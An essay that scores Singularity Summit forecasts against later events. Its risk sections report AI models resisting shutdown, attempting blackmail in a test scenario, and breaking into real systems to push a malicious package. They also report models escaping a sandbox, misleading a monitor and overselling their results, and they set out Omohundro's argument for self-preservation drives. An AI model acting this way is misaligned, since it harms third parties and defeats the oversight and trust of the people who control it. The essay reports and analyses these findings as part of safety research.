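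Steady growth fits the view of Rodney Brooks, who called his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event." *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007) quotes him as saying that AGI was a matter of "when", not "if", and that the world would be very different before it appeared. He complained that films take the present world and add one thing. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) reports that he thought someone was about as likely to build an AGI by accident as to build a 747 in the back yard by accident.

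Brooks did not say how long the period would last, so his main claim is *not testable*, although events so far fit it. Language models improved release by release, and people still disagree about whether AGI is here. Norvig later told Info-Tech that there would be no moment when people say AGI has arrived. Hassabis expects that in ten years people will see that they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). None of this rules out a sudden jump later. Brooks was less accurate on details. He expected many people to have neural implants by the time AGI emerged, but in early 2026 only about twenty had one from Neuralink, the best-known maker. His comparison with the 747 was also imperfect, because engineers built language models on purpose but many of the models' abilities surprised them.

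His clearest forecasts were about music players. According to Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, he said that an iPod would hold the contents of the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020. He used a formula for the storage that $400 would buy:

capacity in gigabytes = 10 × 2^(year − 2003)

For 2007 the formula gives 160 gigabytes, the capacity of the largest iPod, which Apple had announced three days before the talk. For 2013 it gives 10,240 gigabytes, but the largest iPod still held 160. For 2020 it gives 1.3 million gigabytes, but the $399 iPod held 256. Both later forecasts were wrong. Streaming had removed the reason to build an iPod that large, but even a plain $400 hard disk in 2020 held only about one-eightieth of the predicted amount.

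### Borrowing from the brain

Two days before his talk at the 2010 summit, Demis Hassabis explained his research plan in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to find the brain's algorithms and implement them on silicon, ignoring the details of neurons and synapses. He thought the main gap was in getting from perception to abstract knowledge, for example from an image to the idea of a city. His own research was on memory, imagination and the hippocampus, a brain region important to both. He chose memory and imagination because AI did them badly, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

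DeepMind did use some of this. Its first famous program, which learned to play Atari games, stored past moments of play and trained on them again in random order. The company compared this to the way the hippocampus replays recent experience during rest, but Long-Ji Lin had already published the machine-learning version in 1992. In 2018 DeepMind trained a network to navigate and found units inside it that behaved like grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. The result was striking, but later systems made little use of it.

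The larger advances mostly came from elsewhere. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search that computer scientists had developed for games. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on decades of laboratory measurements and on comparisons between related proteins. DeepMind's Gemini models depend on the transformer, which came from researchers at Google working on machine translation. Models now connect pictures with ideas such as "city" because they were trained on huge numbers of images paired with text.

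Hassabis was partly right. Artificial neural networks came from ideas about the brain, but those ideas were decades old in 2010, and new findings in neuroscience contributed much less than he hoped. He was right to work on algorithms rather than biological detail.

Other speakers took the infant as their model for AI. Sam Adams of IBM, whose Joshua Blue project aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old, told the 2007 summit that the only path was the one people had taken themselves, Bailey reports. A year later, Goertzel told an audience that included Wood about a sequence of increasingly advanced applications for OpenCog. It began with virtual dogs that learn to dance, went on to talking parrots and babies, and ended with virtual scientists that read academic papers. Language models now read papers in bulk, and their makers didn't build virtual dogs or babies first, so Adams was wrong that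 there was only one path, at least to that ability.

### Copying a whole brain

Hassabis rejected whole brain emulation as a route to AGI, saying it was at least 50 years away. At the 2009 summit, however, Anders Sandberg had presented a technical roadmap for it, and Randal Koene had argued that humanity needed it. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap", which Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, describes how engineers would slice and scan a preserved brain, trace its wiring with software and then run a model of it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simple model of every neuron firing would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a detailed electrical model about 10²². A supercomputer reached the lower figure in 2022.

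Dharmendra Modha of IBM gave the boldest date. According to Wood, he told the 2008 summit that his laboratory should be able to simulate an entire human brain at full speed by 2018. He was wrong. In 2012 the laboratory simulated 530 billion simple neurons, more than a human brain has, but about 1,500 times slower than real time. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation of 86 billion neurons that still ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Neither simulation copied the detailed wiring of any actual person's brain.

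Brain maps are much further behind. The best-known complete map of an adult animal's brain, which the FlyWire project published in 2024, covers a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million connections. Even a perfect map would lack much of what a simulation needs, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes with experience. Researchers have run a simplified model on the fly's wiring and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding, but the model is well short of reproducing a fly.

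The economist Robin Hanson took emulation as his starting point in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012). In a lecture abstract two months later, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2012), he expected emulations "sometime in roughly a century". That prediction is *not yet due*, and neither is Hassabis's figure, which runs to 2060. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson made a riskier prediction, that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. It is still open, but it could now come true only if brain scanning advanced extraordinarily or AI were measured very harshly.

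### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, gave the 2012 summit a talk called "AI and the Barrier of Meaning." The phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through it. Mitchell complained that machines processed words and images without grasping what they meant. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) contrasted people, who understand the situations they encounter, with AI systems, which lacked a humanlike understanding of the concepts their makers were trying to teach them.

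The claim that AI faced a barrier of meaning was *right* about AI in 2012. Programs of the time could label a dog in a photograph but could not reliably tell that someone was walking it. Current models easily describe such scenes, answer questions about them and explain jokes that depend on them. They have passed the barrier if meaning is whatever those tasks require, but the claim is *not testable* if meaning is something inside the system that no task can reveal.

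Mitchell's own experiments support a position between those two. She and her colleagues built ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees how a few coloured grids change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each group of puzzles tests one simple idea, such as "inside" or "above". In 2023 people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33%. By 2025 the best reasoning models matched people when given the grids as text. But when Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked the models to state their rules, the models turned out to rely on superficial shortcuts more often than people did. When the grids were given as pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although many of the rules they stated were correct. The models therefore still differ from people in how they think, but the differences are narrower than the barrier Mitchell described in 2012.

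Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* reproduces a passage in which Mitchell was "certain these latest forecasts will fall short". Mind Matters' *Machines just don’t do meaning* (2018) quotes the forecasts she was answering, including Shane Legg's that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. On the strict definition of AGI, she has been right about Legg's date, but by a much smaller margin than "certain" suggests. She later proposed that humanlike concepts might require a body. Models without bodies have since learned to use many concepts, though not always as humans do.

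### Robots and jobs

Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, told the 2008 summit that robots would take over the work of McDonald's staff, Walmart shop assistants, drivers, construction workers and teachers. Wood's report of the talk includes no dates, so the claim as reported is *not testable*. In his 2003 online essay *Robotic Nation*, Brain suggested that robots could take half of American jobs by about 2055, a prediction that is *not yet due*.

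So far there is little sign that robots are replacing workers in the jobs Brain named. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of American fast-food and counter workers rose from about 2.7 million in 2008 to 3.8 million in 2024, although the 2024 category is slightly wider. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million to 2.1 million over the same period. The number of shop assistants fell from 4.4 million to under 4 million, but online shopping is a likelier cause than robots. The unemployment rate was 6.5% in the month Brain spoke and 4.3% in January 2026.

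Brooks may yet prove right about driving. He told the 2007 audience that the distance robots could drive on their own was doubling every two years, from a cart that covered 20 metres in six hours in 1978 to Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 212-kilometre desert race in 2005. His arithmetic is sound, but the trend could not have continued, because by 2026 a car would have to travel 300,000 kilometres in six hours. A better measure is the total distance cars have driven without a human driver. Waymo, Google's sister company, had reached 127 million miles by September 2025, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It is now a real business, but it still accounts for a tiny part of American driving.

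In his summit interview Norvig endorsed a test from the entrepreneur Barney Pell: advanced general AI will have arrived when a computer can get most of the jobs that a high-school graduate gets. Current AI fails this test, largely because so many of those jobs involve manual work. Office work came under pressure sooner. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain some of that fall. The list of threatened jobs that Wood wrote down in 2008 includes neither programmers nor call-centre staff.

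## What dangers AI would bring

Warnings are harder to score than predicted dates. Most of the dangers that speakers described would come from systems far more capable than any yet built, so a claim about what a superintelligence would do is usually scored *condition not met*. Humanity's survival to December 2026 is almost no evidence for or against such a claim, and if the worst warnings had come true, nobody would be alive to score them. But some steps in these arguments can be checked, because they apply to any machine that pursues a goal, including those that companies now sell.

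### Bostrom's map of disasters

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, spoke about existential risk at the first summit. According to the transcript in *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (Bostrom, 2007), he graded risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly each person is affected) and probability. A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure. The loss of a beetle species affects every later generation, but hardly anyone would notice. An existential risk is extreme in both scope and intensity. It would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

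Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach their potential. In a "shriek", advanced beings achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and in a "whimper", a flourishing civilisation gradually loses what it valued. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" among the bangs and "flawed superintelligence" among the shrieks, so extinction was not his only worry. He also thought badly programmed superintelligence could be a threat even if AI improved gradually.

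He gave no probability for AI by itself. For existential risk as a whole, he cited the philosopher John Leslie's 30% over 500 years, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% over 100 years and his own figure of 25%, and said that all of them were "grabbed from a hat". Twenty years of survival can barely tell such figures apart. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving 20 years is

Leslie: 0.7^(20/500) ≈ 0.99

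Rees: 0.5^(20/100) ≈ 0.87

Survival is therefore only weak evidence for Leslie's figure over Rees's, favouring it by a factor of about 1.1. If most of the danger arrives with superintelligence, surviving the years before it is even weaker evidence.

Bostrom's scheme is *not testable*, because it sorts possibilities without predicting which will happen. His view that superintelligence ranks high among them is now taken seriously. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But their opinions, like his, are about machines that nobody has built.

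### Omohundro's four drives

Bostrom did not explain why a superintelligence would do harm. A year later, Omohundro gave a reason that required neither malice nor any particular design. His argument runs as follows:

1. Everything a machine does uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work.
2. Some patterns of choice waste these resources. People who prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving in circles. People whose beliefs about odds are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.
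3. Evolution removes only the weaknesses that animals actually run into. Omohundro once saw a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A machine that can redesign itself would look for such weaknesses in advance and remove them.
4. A machine with none of these weaknesses must behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks. It has a utility function U, which gives each outcome s a value, and beliefs P about how likely each outcome is. It chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) U(s).
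5. For almost any utility function, having more resources and running for longer raise expected utility. The machine will therefore tend towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition of resources and creativity, meaning the search for new ways to reach its goal.

A chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, even if no programmer mentioned survival. Suppose it would win 1,000 more games if left running, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off now. Preventing the shutdown is worth an expected 100 wins, so the program will do it if that means giving up fewer than 100. It will also protect its utility function, because a version of itself with other goals would win fewer games. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because an explicit goal can override them, at some loss to the program's other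 goals.

The argument assumes that the machine maximises a fixed utility function over states of the world, but a machine can avoid wasteful choices without doing so. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour, even a robot's constant twitching, maximises some utility function if the function can refer to the robot's whole history. A machine will seek resources only if its goals also concern results in the world, over a period long enough for the resources to be useful. Real chess programs have never resisted being switched off, because they choose only among chess moves. The case of language models is less clear, because nobody writes a utility function into them and the goals they pursue vary with their instructions.

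### Shutdown and resource-seeking in tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, often disabled the shutdown program. They did so less often when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The same year, Anthropic researchers put models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many tried blackmail, although the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives.

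Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that Palisade's instructions were unclear, since the models had been asked both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade also tried clearer wordings but still saw some models resist. The reply is a good objection to the claim that machines fear death, but a weaker one to Omohundro's prediction that they would preserve themselves as a means to other goals. It does count against his view of how strong the drive would be, because he expected an agent to do "almost anything" to avoid its own death, and one clear sentence was often enough to stop these models from resisting.

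The clearest example of resource-seeking comes from outside a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

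This is Omohundro's acquisition drive on a small scale. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, which is nearly the opposite of self-preservation, and broke into outside systems after the attempt failed.

None of the original prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when parts of its attack were rerun with added hints that nobody had authorised it. Stronger hints that the target was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of what Opus 4.7 did, but less of what Mythos 5 did.

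Omohundro's forecast is *condition not met* for machines that fully redesign themselves. But he said his argument applied to all AIs, and that broader claim is *partly right*. Current models sometimes protect themselves or seek resources without being told to, but they do so inconsistently and only to complete a single task.

### Salamon's four claims

Anna Salamon, a new member of the Singularity Institute's research staff, opened the 2009 summit with four claims. The fullest record of her talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, is a rough live transcript (Salamon).

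She began by claiming that intelligence can radically transform the world. She argued that it works like a lever, because a clever creature can use a little physical power to get a lot more. That is *right*, but human history had shown it long before 2009. She also imagined AI controlling matter atom by atom and expanding outward at the speed of light. She gave no deadline, so this is *not testable*.

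She next claimed that an intelligence explosion may be sudden. She argued that raising a person takes about 20 years, but software can be copied immediately, and experimenters could edit a digital mind and test the result in minutes. Smarter minds would then do the editing. This claim is *not testable* because it only says what "may" happen. But the feedback loop requires AI that can do AI research, and researchers can test whether AI has that ability.

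*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a better training method. Epoch compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both oversold their results in their write-ups. Newer models that already knew the human method also fell short, so coming up with ideas is not the only obstacle.

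The test covers only one invention, and it is demanding. Most human researchers given the same chip time would probably not match a published success either. Other evidence shows very fast progress. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites estimates from METR, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities. METR estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling every four or five months. When METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 in June, it could not find the limit of the model's abilities but judged the model "roughly on-trend". So far, progress has been fast but without a sudden jump.

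A jump could begin inside a company before outsiders notice. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

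The wording of Salamon's third claim is uncertain. In the transcript, she first says that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would" kill us and later that it "could". *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, which Ronald Bailey wrote for Reason just after the event, uses "might". The verdict is *condition not met* for "would" and *not testable* for "could". She argued that a powerful AI would rearrange matter to suit its goals, and that most rearrangements of people would kill them. This argument makes most sense if an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. Developers train models on human writing and then on human preferences, which is far from a random draw. However, the PyPI incident shows that a model can still ignore harm to others while finishing its task.

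Salamon's last claim was that a controlled intelligence explosion could save us, but that control would be difficult and had to work the first time. Her claim about rescue is *condition not met*, and she has been *right* about the difficulty. Anthropic's checks before release did not show that Mythos 5 could misbehave so badly, and Anthropic found no single cause when it investigated later. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Other new safeguards would have caught it.

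In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

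Reason reported an exchange at the same summit that now looks prescient. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested running a self-improving AI in a leak-proof computing environment and releasing it only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that it could pretend to be friendly. Ordinary test environments have since leaked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated one. In a separate British government test of Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious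 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British testers disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell that they were being tested. If they could tell, their good behaviour would not show that they were safe to release, as Chalmers's plan requires, even if they were not deliberately pretending.

So far, developers have been able to study each failure and retrain their models. Salamon warned that an intelligence explosion would give them no second attempt, and nothing has tested that warning yet.

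### Thiel's show of hands

According to Reason, Peter Thiel named seven scenarios at the 2009 summit and asked the audience which worried them most. Bailey watched the raised hands and estimated a percentage for each scenario, including 5% for killer robots. These figures are sometimes cited as odds from Thiel's talk, but they are estimates of the audience's vote, not his forecasts. A New Atlantis blogger who was also watching came up with somewhat different numbers.

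| Scenario | Reason's estimate | The New Atlantis's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Robots kill everyone | 5% | 10% |
| Biological terrorism or a runaway biotech disaster | 30% | 30% |
| War in the Middle East | 25% | 20% |
| A totalitarian state | 10% | 15% |
| The Singularity takes too long | 30% | 30% |

Bailey also reported 5% each for runaway nanotechnology and global warming, for a total of 110%. The blogger's figures add up to 105% even without those two. Rough counting or people voting twice could explain the excess. The percentages measure what a friendly audience feared, so they cannot be given a Brier score.

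Thiel was most worried that the Singularity would come too late. Without rapid technological progress, he argued, rich countries would grow too slowly to meet their commitments, and Americans might have to save 40% of their incomes and retire at 80. He gave no date, so this is *not testable*. Americans still save only about 5% of their disposable income. He also predicted that there would be no more bubbles for twenty years, because people had become too wary. The twenty years end in October 2029, but the prediction is already *wrong*. Bitcoin, for example, lost about three-quarters of its value in the year after November 2021.

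### Who should control AI

In 2007 Hughes suggested that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. Less powerful systems might need a licence, as cars do. He pointed to export controls as a model, citing a 1996 agreement among 40 countries that covered supercomputers and encryption software. This was a proposal, and in 2026 private companies own the most capable models, but the American government has moved a little in his direction. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported in June that an export-control directive was keeping Claude Fable 5 from the public. According to TMTPost's *GPT-5.6来了，Fable 5慌了？* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations at the government's request, then to everyone on 9 July.

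He also warned that minds might evolve by themselves on the internet. His example was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had taken over as many as two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to study it. (Bailey gave the number as more than 50 million, and estimates at the time varied that widely.) The warning has no deadline and is *not testable*, but no such mind is known to have evolved. The trouble has come from models that companies built on purpose and from people who misuse them. Smith (2025) reported on what Anthropic called the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, though human attackers were still behind it.

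Hughes's predictions about the response to dangerous AI were more accurate. He wanted detectors for it, and expected that they would have to use AI and might be too weak for the job. Anthropic has since used Claude to review 9.2 million test records for signs of further break-ins, and the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled had the weakness he feared. In 2007 he could find hardly anyone in cybersecurity who discussed such threats. On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president, Chris Painter, testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

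J. Storrs Hall of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing wanted AI to be open source. According to Bailey, Hall argued that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and that outside audits help keep them in check. He thought that the more people inspected an AI's source code, the more they could trust it. Some companies, including Meta and China's DeepSeek, have published their models' weights, but the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. Openness would also reveal less than Hall expected, because a language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody can yet read the way an inspector reads source code. His comparison with auditing has held up better. METR's reviews are an early version of such audits, although METR has let a client redact most of the key evidence, which few financial auditors would allow.

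Hall also thought that developers should give AI something like a conscience, because fixed rules go out of date. Anthropic took a similar view in its guiding document for Claude, published in January 2026, where it said it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. The risk is that an AI can talk itself into doing something it considers wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 did this in one business simulation, fixing prices after it had described the practice as unethical.

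Vernor Vinge gave the most hopeful of these forecasts in a 2012 talk. He discussed four kinds of superhuman intelligence that might come first: ordinary AI, people with computer-enhanced minds, the world's networked devices, and humanity working together through the internet. He saw a "good chance" that humanity working together would come first and, because it was "profoundly human", could safely guide the others. As evidence, he cited the game Foldit, in which some players without biological training predicted protein shapes better than experts did. AlphaFold has since far outperformed people at that task.

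Vinge's forecast is *not testable*, because it has no deadline and there is no agreed measure of a crowd's intelligence, but events so far point more towards ordinary AI. The online crowd's writing became the models' training data, but a few companies have done most of the work of guiding their development. When an audience member asked how the crowd would reduce the risks, Vinge admitted that he was tempted not to answer, and then said only that it could consider more possibilities. The candidate that frightened him most was the network of devices, which he expected to be about as stable as financial markets. In October 2016 attackers hijacked many cameras and other devices with little or no intelligence, and used them to knock Twitter, Netflix and many other sites offline for much of a day.
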